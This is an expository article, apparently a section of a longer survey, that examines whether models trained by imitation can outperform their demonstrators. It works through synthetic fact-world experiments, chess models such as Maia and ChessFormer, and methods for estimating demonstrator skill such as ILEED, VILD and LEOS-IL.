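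Theorem 2.1 is Abreu and colleagues' rule that, for an exact copy to beat two demonstrators a and b, whichever of them is better on a question must tend to supply more of the data on it. To derive it, let g be a's share of the data on a question, and let d be a's expected reward on it minus b's. An exact copy earns g times a's reward plus (1 − g) times b's. Compared with b, it therefore gains g × d, and compared with a, it gains −(1 − g) × d. To beat both of them over the whole test, it needs

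average of g × d > 0 and average of (1 − g) × d < 0.

Subtracting the second average from the first gives the theorem's condition:

average of (2g − 1) × d > 0.

Here 2g − 1 is a's share of the data minus b's. In the example, the lawyer's d is +0.4 in law and −0.4 in medicine, and the lawyer's share g is 0.9 in law and 0.1 in medicine. The average of g × d is (0.36 − 0.04)/2 = 0.16, which equals the copy's lead over the doctor.

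The condition is necessary for an exact copy to transcend, but not sufficient. The subtraction combines two requirements, so a large success on one can hide a failure on the other. Suppose the 80% cook supplies three quarters of the data and the 60% cook supplies the rest. The theorem's average is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive, yet the copy scores 75%, below the better cook's 80%. The full test checks the two inequalities separately, and this example fails the one that compares the copy with the better cook. None of this applies at low temperature, where the specialists of Proposition 4 produce transcendence while writing equally about everything.

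### An invented world of facts

To test the three kinds separately, Abreu and colleagues built a network of about 54,500 facts connecting 25,000 entities. They took its structure from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that the facts could not already be in a language model's training data. Simulated demonstrators then wrote paragraphs stating what they believed about the entities. The researchers trained a model on these paragraphs and measured the share of facts it completed correctly.

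In the denoising experiments, each demonstrator knew a fixed fraction of the facts and held a false belief about each of the others. The false beliefs were made by replacing the correct entity with a random one of the same type, such as one country with another. Learning from 100 demonstrators who each knew 20% of the facts, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the demonstrators. For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 demonstrators give the right answer and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common by a wide margin. With only five such demonstrators, there is a 33% chance that none of them knows a given fact.

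The effect is large because Abreu and colleagues drew every false belief independently. It confirms that a trained network can recover the truth from a mostly wrong crowd, as the theory implies, but it doesn't test whether real crowds make independent errors. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, which is why they went on to study selection.

That experiment divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each demonstrator a different accuracy s in each cluster. Each demonstrator knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. When writing about an entity, a demonstrator included a fact with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, demonstrators never wrote about clusters where they knew nothing. At α = 0.8, they still included facts from those clusters a fifth of the time. With enough demonstrators, the models came close to perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge,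 and accuracy rose with α.

This is weaker evidence for selection than it first appears. Abreu and colleagues tried only values of α from 0.8 to 1, at which demonstrators largely kept to their subjects. The false beliefs also seem to have been random swaps again, so many of them could have cancelled out because they differed between demonstrators. If a demonstrator knows 1% of the clusters perfectly and nothing about the rest, then at α = 0.8 they write roughly twenty false statements for every true one. If a model learned well from such text, much of its accuracy would come from denoising. A cleaner test would give all the non-experts the same false belief, so that only the experts' greater output could outweigh it.

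### Questions that no demonstrator could answer

Denoising and selection require somebody to give the right answer at least some of the time, but generalization can work even when nobody does. If one demonstrator knows who wrote a film and another knows which prize that writer won, neither can say which prize the film's writer won, but a learner trained on both might. Abreu and colleagues tested such two-step questions on a larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each demonstrator knew a single cluster of facts and made no errors. The training data also included up to 80,000 two-step examples in which a single demonstrator knew both facts. The test questions always combined facts from different demonstrators.

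A learner can memorize every two-step answer separately, or it can store the single facts once and look up two in a row. Looking up two facts takes less storage once the number of two-step examples exceeds the number of single facts plus some fixed overhead for combining them. If training favors the simpler solution, the learner will combine facts, and it can then combine facts from different demonstrators.

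With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing the most common suitable answer. It had learned nearly all of the single facts. Rephrasing the paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%, but rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference. The examples outnumber the 54,500 facts, so by the simplicity argument the model should combine facts unless doing so has a large fixed overhead, yet it failed on about two thirds of the questions. Accuracy was still rising with the number of examples, but the demonstrators' knowledge limits how many there can be.

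Newer models have the same difficulty. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. When the models had to combine two facts that they demonstrably knew, they succeeded in only 37% to 64% of cases. When both facts were in the prompt, under invented names, the models succeeded every time. For chains of four or more facts from memory, accuracy was 12% or lower.

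Written reasoning avoids much of this problem. When Abreu and colleagues trained their model to name the intermediate entity before answering, its accuracy on questions that required facts from two demonstrators rose to over 60%. The model first names the film's writer and then only has to recall that writer's prize. They point out that this turns generalization back into selection, because each step requires only a fact that some demonstrator knew.

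## Do models trained on human games beat the players they copied?

In the invented world of facts, the experimenters scattered the demonstrators' errors at random. Chess players make their own errors, and online chess sites record both their moves and their strength. The sites calculate a player's rating from past results. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

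1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points is worth a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points is worth 91%. A program that plays rated games gets a number on the same scale as the people it copied, which makes it easy, at least in principle, to see whether it has overtaken them.

Maia, released in 2020, is a family of neural networks that predict a human player's next move. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) describes nine versions, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. Together, the versions learned from over 100 million games on Lichess, a free chess site. Maia predicts a person's exact move up to 53% of the time. Leela and Stockfish, two engines that look for the best move, match human moves about 43% and 38% of the time.

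Every version of Maia plays above the level of the players it learned from. Anderson and colleagues explain that playing against Maia 1100 is more like playing a committee of 1100-rated players than a single one, because the members' idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out. This is the majority-vote effect of low-temperature sampling, observed four years before Zhang and colleagues wrote down the theory, and it occurs only when the program favors the most likely move.

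A committee still makes the errors its members share. In one position that Anderson and colleagues show, the different versions predict that people keep playing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500, so a committee of 1100-rated players would vote for it too.

Lichess' *maia1* profile page has listed the 1100 version of Maia at 1582 in classical games, 1513 in rapid and 1432 in blitz. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed, so these numbers don't show that Maia plays better in slow games. But even its blitz rating is more than 200 points above about 1200, the top rating of the players it learned from. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1432 should score 79% against one rated 1200.

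Some of this lead may come from the clock rather than from better moves. People lose some games by running out of time, which lowers their ratings without making their recorded moves any worse. A bot that never gets into time trouble avoids those losses, so it earns a higher rating even if its moves are no better than theirs.

### The ChessFormer experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether low temperature produces transcendence. They trained several transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 50 million parameters each. The data came from about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023, and each model learned only from games by players below a maximum rating. They named the models ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 after these maximum ratings.

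The models trained on the written record of each game, one character at a time, with the result but without the players' ratings. They never received a picture of the board or the rules of chess. They had to infer where the pieces stood from the list of moves, rather like a person playing blindfolded.

Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three of its weaker levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Zhang and colleagues repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At the highest temperature, a model plays more randomly than its training data.

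At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above the best players in their data, though the paper also reports about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. ChessFormer 1500 did not outperform the best players in its data at any temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish opponents. At each of the model's turns, they sampled 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and another 100 at temperature 0.75, then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

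| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Plays Stockfish's best move | Plays one of Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature gains an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move. Zhang and colleagues report that the gain is concentrated in a small number of positions and exceeds five points in some of them. This fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably for a while and then make one serious mistake, which a vote can often avoid. Even at the lowest temperature, the model finds the best move less than a third of the time. It improves largely by choosing bad moves less often.

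A gain of two points per move is substantial because the model made about 38 moves per game. But the gains can't simply be added up, which would give an implausible 82 points per game. Stockfish's estimates assume much better play afterward than ChessFormer can manage, so an advantage gained on one move may disappear a few moves later.

The theory describes a vote among demonstrators who all act in every situation, but after about move 15 almost every chess game is unique, so the data usually contains only one recorded move for a position. The network has to estimate what other players would have done from their moves in similar positions, so the vote is partly hypothetical. The method works anyway, which is more impressive than the theorem, since the theorem assumes unlimited data. The method's success depends on the network correctly judging which positions are similar.

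### Why did the 1500 model stop at its cap?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with noise added. If stronger players make fewer scattered errors, a vote has fewer errors to correct.

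To check this, they sampled a million games from each of the three data sets and found positions with more than 100 recorded moves. For each position, they calculated the normalized entropy of the moves, which is 0 if everybody plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. Average entropy was lower in the data sets with higher rating caps, as they had predicted.

This is suggestive, but entropy doesn't measure whether errors cancel. Suppose that in one position 40% of players find the best move, 45% make the same mistake, and 15% divide evenly among fifteen other moves. In another position, 70% find the best move and six mistakes get 5% each. The first position has an entropy of 2.04 bits and the second 1.66, so with equal numbers of legal moves the first counts as more diverse. Yet a copy at temperature zero always makes the common mistake in the first position and finds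 the best move in the second.

The positions in the sample are also unrepresentative. To have more than 100 recorded moves, a position must come from the opening, the start of the middlegame or a common endgame. In the opening, much of the variety comes from players preferring different good moves. The blunders that decide most amateur games come later, in positions that occur only once in the data.

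A simpler explanation is that a network of this size, playing without being shown the board, cannot get much beyond 1500 whatever games it trains on. ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 reached about the same rating despite having different caps, as one would expect if something other than the players were limiting them. Anderson and colleagues' remark that every Maia plays above its band, including the one for 1900, also fits this explanation. If players rated 1500 were already too uniform for a vote to help, Maia 1900 should not have played above its band. The comparison isn't clean, however, because Maia is given the board position and each version learned from a narrow band of players instead of everybody below a cap.

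Later experiments on similar networks show how much playing without seeing the board weakens a model. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of the same size on the same kind of text. The models completed only about 78% to 87% of games without an illegal move, and any illegal move lost the game. When five of them were restricted to legal moves, their scores against a weak Stockfish rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. Trouble keeping track of the pieces would lower a model's rating regardless of how well its teachers played. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help show whether this trouble or a lack of diversity in the games better explains the limit. If the larger network also stopped at 1500, lack of diversity would look like the better explanation.

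### How reliable are the ratings?

ChessFormer's rating is an indirect estimate. Zhang and colleagues first had the three Stockfish levels play several hundred games on Lichess against the Maia bots for 1100, 1500 and 1900, whose ratings come from games with people. This gave the Stockfish levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error between 45 and 59 points. ChessFormer then played Stockfish, but it never played the people whose ratings it is supposed to have passed.

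All three opponents are also stronger than the model. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 36 points in 100 games against the first, nine against the second and two against the third. Most of the information about ChessFormer 1000 therefore comes from its games against the first opponent, which plays in an unusual way. Frisoni and colleagues explain that the weaker levels of Stockfish still analyze the position deeply but sometimes pick an inferior move at random. A model could do better or worse against such play than against a person with the same rating.

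Stockfish's official rating estimates, which come from tournaments between its own levels, are 1468 for level 1 and 2204 for level 5. The first is 84 points lower than the value Zhang and colleagues used, and the second is 62 points higher. Both sets may be right, because ratings depend on the pool of opponents, the hardware and the time allowed. Frisoni and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating, and no two used the same combination of rating system, opponents and number of games.

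Their own experiments include an indirect check on the ChessFormers, in which they trained each of the three models further on the games of individual grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. The resulting models scored somewhat better when the starting model had a higher cap, so the 1500 model was not the weakest starting point. But this check compares the further-trained models and does not re-rate the originals.

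A fourth starting point, a model of the same size that Karvonen had trained on Lichess games without a rating cap, did clearly better than the other three. Before further training, it scored 54.1% against Stockfish's level 0, which the official estimates put at about 1320. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating of roughly 1350. If the best starting point was also the strongest player before further training, the ChessFormers would rate below 1350 in the same test, well short of 1500.

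Part of the discrepancy comes from the rules. Frisoni and colleagues ended a game at the first illegal move, while Zhang and colleagues allowed five attempts, and the two rating scales don't line up exactly. Still, the ratings could plausibly be off by 100 or even 200 points. ChessFormer 1000 would keep a lead after an error of that size, because it is ahead by 450 to 500 points, but ChessFormer 1300 is ahead by only 200 and might not. The effect of temperature is the most reliable result, because each model faced the same opponents under the same rules at every temperature.

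Playing rated games against people would avoid the chain of comparisons, but Frisoni and colleagues point out that this is slow, and that people willing to challenge an unknown bot may differ from players in general. The second problem also applies to Maia's Lichess ratings.

### Imitators of strong players

All the clear successes so far involve copying amateurs. Frisoni and colleagues' models copied ten of the world's best players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, whose ratings in the recorded games averaged 2817. Each model started from Karvonen's model and then learned from about 1,200 to 11,000 of one player's games.

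All ten models became stronger than the one they started from. The best scored 65.6% against Stockfish's level 0, up from 54.1%. By the Elo formula, that is a rating of about 1430, nearly 1,400 points below the player it imitated. A larger network that combined five of the grandmaster models, switching between them during the game, scored 69.7%, or about 1465. Restricting it to legal moves raised the score to 78.1%, or about 1540. These conversions are rough, but any plausible correction would still leave the models far below the players they imitated.

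Training on games by stronger players improved the network but did not make it better than those players. A likely reason is that a grandmaster often chooses a move by calculating several moves ahead, while the network has to produce the same move without searching. Always playing the move the network rates most likely removes the players' occasional mistakes, but not the errors a small network makes because it doesn't search.

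Allie, a much larger model with 355 million parameters, does better by adding search. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes how it learned from logs of human games to predict moves, thinking times and resignations, and to estimate who is winning. When it plays, it uses those estimates to look ahead, searching longer in positions where a person would think longer. In online games against players rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by only 49 rating points on average. Versions without search, or with a standard search, matched their opponents less closely.

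Allie was trained only on human data and played at grandmaster level against opponents rated around 2500. This is a strong result for imitation, but Allie is designed to match its opponent, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could beat the best players in its data. Allie also isn't pure behavioral cloning, because its search can reject moves that people would probably play.

Chess models don't need search to reach grandmaster strength. Frisoni and colleagues cite models of up to 270 million parameters that learned Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move from 10 million games. These models reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people without searching during play. Their training data included a superhuman engine's evaluation of every legal move in a position, whereas a human game record contains only the move the player chose. So a network can in principle compress a lot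 of calculation into a single step, but it may need far more informative training data than human games provide.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces the architecture used by Maia-3, the newest model in the Maia family. The architecture represents each of the 64 squares separately and gives the network the whole board as input. It is unrelated to the blindfolded ChessFormers of 2024, despite the similar name. On a set of 884,049 blitz positions, Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia.

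Those percentages measure how closely a model imitates people, and a better imitation is not necessarily a stronger player. Monroe and colleagues also put their architecture into the engine Leela, where it added more than 100 Elo points and helped defeat Stockfish in tournaments. This version of Leela trained on games the engine played against itself, so those wins don't show what a model can gain by copying people.

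### What the networks encode about skill

A network that predicts moves well needs some estimate of the player's skill, because a beginner and a master often play differently in the same position. Researchers look for such estimates with linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect information in the network's internal activity. Karvonen applied probes to his chess model in 2024. According to a summary by Frisoni and colleagues, the probes recovered the locations of the pieces, and the model also estimated the players' strength, although its training text contained only moves.

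Frisoni and colleagues note that chess language models also make better predictions when the earlier moves in the game were strong than when they were weak. This suggests a second way low temperature could help ChessFormer. By avoiding scattered blunders, the model produces a game record that looks like that of one of the better players below the cap. Its later predictions may then shift toward what those players would do. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues don't separate this effect from the vote. One could do so by presenting the same positions after strong and weak histories and measuring how the predictions change.

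Maia-2 uses one network for all players and takes skill level as an input. The user chooses one of eleven rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. A low setting produces more blunders. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether the network at that setting also encodes less about the position, or encodes the same information and uses it less.

The researchers defined 172 chess concepts that a program can verify on the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, and trained probes to detect each one in the network. Average accuracy was about 96%. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the rating settings, and probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others. Even when set to play like a beginner, the network still encodes threats that its moves fail to address.

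Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of the parameters. On positions held back for testing, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the new layer only on activity from the highest setting, the share in the lowest band still reached 80.0%, so most of the improvement did not come from learning patterns specific to the low settings.

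In another experiment, the researchers left all the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. Both experiments indicate that the network has encoded more knowledge than its weak play shows.

A higher rating setting changes the model's choice of move and also makes it rely more on deeper layers, even though the learned weights stay fixed. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed the contributions of Maia-3's attention heads one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the score of a move. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different squares. For forks that attack the king and queen at once, raising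 the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average depth of the heads that mattered 0.52 to 0.88 layers further into the eight-layer network, depending on the piece. Quiet moves and blunders showed smaller shifts in the same direction.

Jiao and colleagues measured Maia-2's rise from 14.4% to 82.8% only on positions where the model blundered at the lowest setting, switched to the best move at some higher setting and never switched back. The lowest setting therefore scores zero by construction, and the 14.4% comes from the next setting up, in the same band. At the highest setting, the model already chose the best move every time. The experiment shows that the low settings can recover moves that the model finds at high settings, but it didn't test positions that the model gets wrong at every setting.

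The retrained layers aren't general chess players either. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, using the best move as the correct answer. On positions involving other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the original model in every band but the lowest. To use them in a game, someone would first have to identify which concept mattered in each position, and that skill is a large part of what makes a player strong.

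The most important caveat for transcendence is that Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones. The chess knowledge it encodes at the lowest setting may come entirely from the games of people rated 2000 and above. If so, the experiment shows that a network can encode expert knowledge while imitating a beginner, but not that it can gain that knowledge by copying beginners. ChessFormer 1000 would be a better test of that, since no player in its data was rated above 1000. If probes and a retrained output layer revealed much stronger play there too, the network would have learned more from weak players than a vote among their moves can capture.

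## Can a learner tell which demonstrators are skilled?

A learner that knew which demonstrators were skilled could copy them and mostly ignore the others. The chess model Maia-2 can take a player's rating as an input because chess sites calculate one for every player. Recordings of people driving, cooking or steering robots usually have no skill ratings and at most name the person. Without scores or rewards, a learner's main evidence of skill is how the demonstrators' choices agree and differ.

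Statisticians first faced this problem with unreliable labelers, such as doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each labeler's error rate when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the one most labelers gave in each case, and estimates how often each labeler disagrees with those guesses. It then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

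Suppose the learner has so far estimated that one labeler answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. On a new question, the two others disagree with the first. If the first is right, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and if the first is wrong, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the first labeler has an 80% chance of being right, although a majority vote would choose the other answer.

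Like Condorcet's jury theorem, the calculation assumes that labelers make independent errors and are right more often than not. The second assumption is needed because the same labels would be just as probable if every correct answer were reversed and every labeler who seemed 90% accurate were really 10% accurate. A learner therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether the labelers are usually right or usually wrong.

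### Fitting the policy and the skills together

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, applied this idea to behavior. Their method, ILEED, has to cope with demonstrators who may never face the same situation, and with tasks in which the best policy sometimes varies its actions. It assumes that all demonstrators try to follow one common policy π. In situation s, demonstrator i follows it with probability ρᵢ(s), which is their skill there, and otherwise picks at random from all n actions:

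πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) × π(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / n.

ILEED lets skill vary by giving each situation a list of numbers for how much it draws on each of several abilities, and each demonstrator a list for how much of each ability they have. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts the policy and both kinds of list together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. If one demonstrator often departs from what others do in similar situations, lowering that person's skill improves the fit and reduces the influence of their actions on the policy. If every skill is 1, the method reduces to behavioral cloning.

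### Skill or randomness?

Suppose A and B each face a situation with four possible actions. A takes action 1 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. B takes action 1 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. At least two explanations fit:

| Common policy | A's skill | B's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes action 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A's own policy, action 1 85% of the time | 1 | 0.25 |

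If the common policy always takes action 1, A should take it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 25% = 85%, and B with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 25% = 40%. If the common policy is A's own, B should take action 1 with probability 0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 25% = 40%, and each other action with probability 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%. Both explanations match every number exactly, as does any common policy between these two, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. The records show that A has four times B's skill, but not how much better than A the common policy is.

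Suppose that action 1 earns a point and the others earn nothing. Always taking action 1 earns 1 on average, while A's policy earns 0.85. A plain clone that mixes the two demonstrators equally earns 0.625. ILEED therefore beats the clone under either explanation, but it beats the best demonstrator only if A's other actions were lapses. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, A might be varying its actions on purpose, and a learner that removed the variation would play worse.

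If mistakes are random and data is unlimited, a plain clone at temperature zero would also take action 1 every time. Estimating skill helps when data is limited and erratic demonstrators outnumber a few reliable ones, or when the learner should keep some variation in its actions.

Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best-fitting policy is unique under certain conditions. The most important are that the learner already knows which abilities each situation requires, and that these requirements overlap in the right way. Their appendix gives an example with three situations and three actions. One situation requires only the first ability, another only the second, and the third requires both.

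Neither demonstrator ever takes action 1 in the situation that requires both abilities. Random choices would sometimes have produced it, so both must have a skill of practically 1 there. One of them acts almost at random when only the second ability matters, so they must have an enormous amount of the first to be flawless when both matter. They must then also be flawless when only the first matters, which means that their mixture of 80%, 10% and 10% in that situation must be the common policy. A sharper policy would contradict what they did in the other situations.

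This works because ILEED lets a surplus of one ability make up for a lack of another, but people's abilities may not combine that way. For example, an excellent driver who cannot read a map may still make a mistake on the way to an unfamiliar address.

The proof also doesn't establish a unique set of skill levels and a unique policy when each demonstrator's skill is the same in every situation. One could then multiply everyone's skill by the same factor, as long as nobody's exceeds 1, and make the policy more random everywhere to compensate. Beliaev and colleagues used a single skill level per demonstrator in all but one of their experiments, because letting it vary did not improve performance. In those tests, something other than the theorem must have determined which policy was learned, perhaps the limited data or the networks' starting values.

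### What the tests measure

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, improving the final reward by 7% on average and by up to 60%. The 21 appears to include ties, because the published tables show ILEED with the highest score in 13 settings, tied for the highest in eight and behind in two. Sixteen of the settings come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world games, and seven from human control of a robot arm.

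For MiniGrid, the researchers trained a program to play each game and created demonstrators by replacing some of its actions with random ones. In a game about avoiding obstacles, one demonstrator followed the program 99% of the time and nine others only 1% of the time. Skill estimation should handle this case best, and ILEED scored 0.91 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.18 for behavioral cloning.

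But ILEED also won by 0.94 to 0.63 when all ten demonstrators followed the program 99% of the time. These demonstrators were equally skilled, so part of ILEED's advantage must come from something other than detecting differences in skill.

The robot-arm results raise the same doubt. The task was again to put a square nut on a rod, and the data set groups its six operators into a better, an okay and a worse pair. With training data from one pair at a time, ILEED's success rate was about 7 to 8 percentage points higher than that of the strongest cloning method. The gain fell to 3 or 4 points with two pairs pooled, and with all six people both methods succeeded 78% of the time. If the gains came mainly from telling good operators from bad ones, we would expect them to grow as more pairs were pooled. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the individual differences are uncertain, but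 the trend does not fit the paper's explanation.

The chess test is better evidence that the method can rank people. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from players rated 1000 to 2000 and sorted the players into five groups by rating. Without using the ratings as quality labels, ILEED ranked the groups in the right order, with estimated skills of 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329, although the top two are practically equal. Ranking large groups that the researchers had already sorted is easier than ranking individual players.

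ILEED measures skill relative to the policy it has learned, and that policy was poor, so those values don't mean that the weakest group plays well 92% of the time. The learned policy's moves lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns on average, counting an unavoidable checkmate as 100 pawns, compared with 4.00 for behavioral cloning and 12.30 for random moves.

Whether ILEED beats its best demonstrator depends on the task. In another MiniGrid test, ten demonstrators had different amounts of random noise, up to 50%. Over 100 trials, the learned policy outscored the best of them every time in an empty room, 95% of the time in a game with lava, 29% of the time with obstacles and never in a door-unlocking game. In the door game, the original program scored 0.87, but a version that acted randomly a tenth of the time scored 0.90. The random actions freed it when it got stuck, a benefit that would be lost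 if a method treated all randomness as error.

ILEED succeeded most clearly when the demonstrators were specialists. Each of three demonstrators had mastered a different one of three games and played the other two almost entirely at random. The best demonstrator averaged 0.44 across the games, while ILEED averaged 0.70. ILEED's score fell to 0.19 when the researchers had it assign each demonstrator a single skill level for all situations, and to 0.10 when they removed the demonstrators' identities. This was the only experiment in which skill had to depend on the situation. When the demonstrators instead followed the trained program half of the time in their weaker games, ILEED scored 0.86, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.90.

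### What other methods need to know

If someone can recognize good behavior, the learner doesn't have to infer skill from agreement. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) use confidence scores, which estimate the probability that a recorded action came from an optimal policy. They argue that a basketball fan can provide such scores without being able to play like a professional.

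Their two methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behavior from the recordings. Meanwhile, the learner practices in the environment and gets rewards for behavior that the classifier labels as recorded. If the recorded behavior is imperfect, the learner's behavior becomes imperfect too.

2IWIL trains a second classifier on the scored actions to predict scores for the rest, then weights each action by its score divided by the average score. If the average is one third, an action scored 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7 and one scored 0.1 gets a weight of 0.3. The other method, IC-GAIL, mixes the learner's behavior with the actions judged bad and compares this mixture with the whole data set. Once the two match, the learner's behavior must match the good part of the data.

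In the experiments, one third of the data came from an optimal program and the rest from two partly trained versions of it, and only 20% of the actions had scores. IC-GAIL came close to the optimal program in four simulated movement tasks, but that program was also the best demonstrator, so success meant matching it rather than outperforming it. The scores came from a classifier rather than from people. Wu and colleagues tested random noise in the scores on one task, and both methods tolerated it. Consistent errors, such as a labeler always mistaking showy play for good play, would be a different problem. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no confidence scores for its comparison and used the demonstrators' normalized rewards instead, which gives up the advantage of working without reward labels.

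A small set of trusted demonstrations can replace scores. Discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a classifier to distinguish the trusted set from a larger mixed one and gives more weight to mixed data that resembles the trusted set. It works offline, without practice in the environment. But it can give too little weight to good actions that look unlike anything in the small trusted set.

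*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses neither scores nor trusted examples, but it assumes a particular form of noise. In its model, every demonstrator intends an optimal action but deviates from it at random, and the deviations follow a bell curve whose width differs from person to person. VILD estimates these widths together with a reward function, then improves a policy by practice. Wide curves can explain almost any record, which is a version of ILEED's ambiguity, so VILD penalizes large widths.

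VILD accurately ranked the skill of ten simulated demonstrators, though its estimates for the least skilled were less precise. On one running task, it scored 4,559, compared with 1,244 for the best rival method. The researchers also tried deviations that grew with the size of the movement and changed over time, as they do in human movement. A basic version of VILD then scored 25% to 42% lower across four tasks. The full version, which draws more of its training data from the demonstrators it rates as skilled, lost at most 10% on three tasks and improved on the fourth. Some rival methods also did worse on this data, so it may simply have been harder to learn from.

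### Identity as a clue

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents LEOS-IL, a method that needs little more than the demonstrators' identities and does not assume that their mistakes are random. It assumes that each person's record mixes in unknown proportions the same two kinds of behavior, one optimal and one suboptimal.

A classifier first learns to guess who produced each action. Suppose 90% of Dana's actions and 10% of Eli's are good, and both supply equal amounts of data. An action that is certainly good then has a 90% chance of being Dana's, and one that is certainly bad has a 10% chance. If the classifier gives an action a 74% chance of being Dana's, the chance that it is good is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 80%.

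This conversion requires knowing what proportion of each demonstrator's actions are good, which nobody has supplied. LEOS-IL starts with random proportions, scores the actions, updates the proportions by counting how many of each demonstrator's actions look good, and repeats. If the demonstrators' estimated skills come out nearly the same, it restarts with new random values.

Like Dawid and Skene's method, the method can end up with good and bad reversed. To catch this, an expert checks the labels on a few actions, and the method swaps all the labels if most of those checked are wrong. Pan and colleagues used five checks, though a single check worked about as well in a test on one task. The learner then practices in the environment with the scores as rewards, while the scoring model continues to train on the new attempts.

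The hardest test had six demonstrators, of whose actions only 5% to 15% came from a fully trained program. The rest came from an early version of the same program. The tasks involve moving simulated bodies, and the numbers are average rewards:

| Task | Behavioral cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | GAIL on the good actions only | Fully trained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 | 6,766 |
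| HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 195 | 244 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 | 5,639 |

At first, only 43% to 79% of the actions that LEOS-IL labeled good were actually good. Practice and relabeling raised this to between 88% and almost 100%. On Ant, the initial skill estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.25, well above the true range of 0.05 to 0.15, but they ranked the demonstrators correctly.

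LEOS-IL beat the best demonstrator only in a limited sense, because the good behavior it had to find was already in the data. The most skilled of the six demonstrators took 15% of its actions from the fully trained program, which works out to an average reward of about 2,090 on Ant. LEOS-IL earned almost three times as much, but this was still only 88% of the fully trained program's reward, and on the other tasks it reached only about half.

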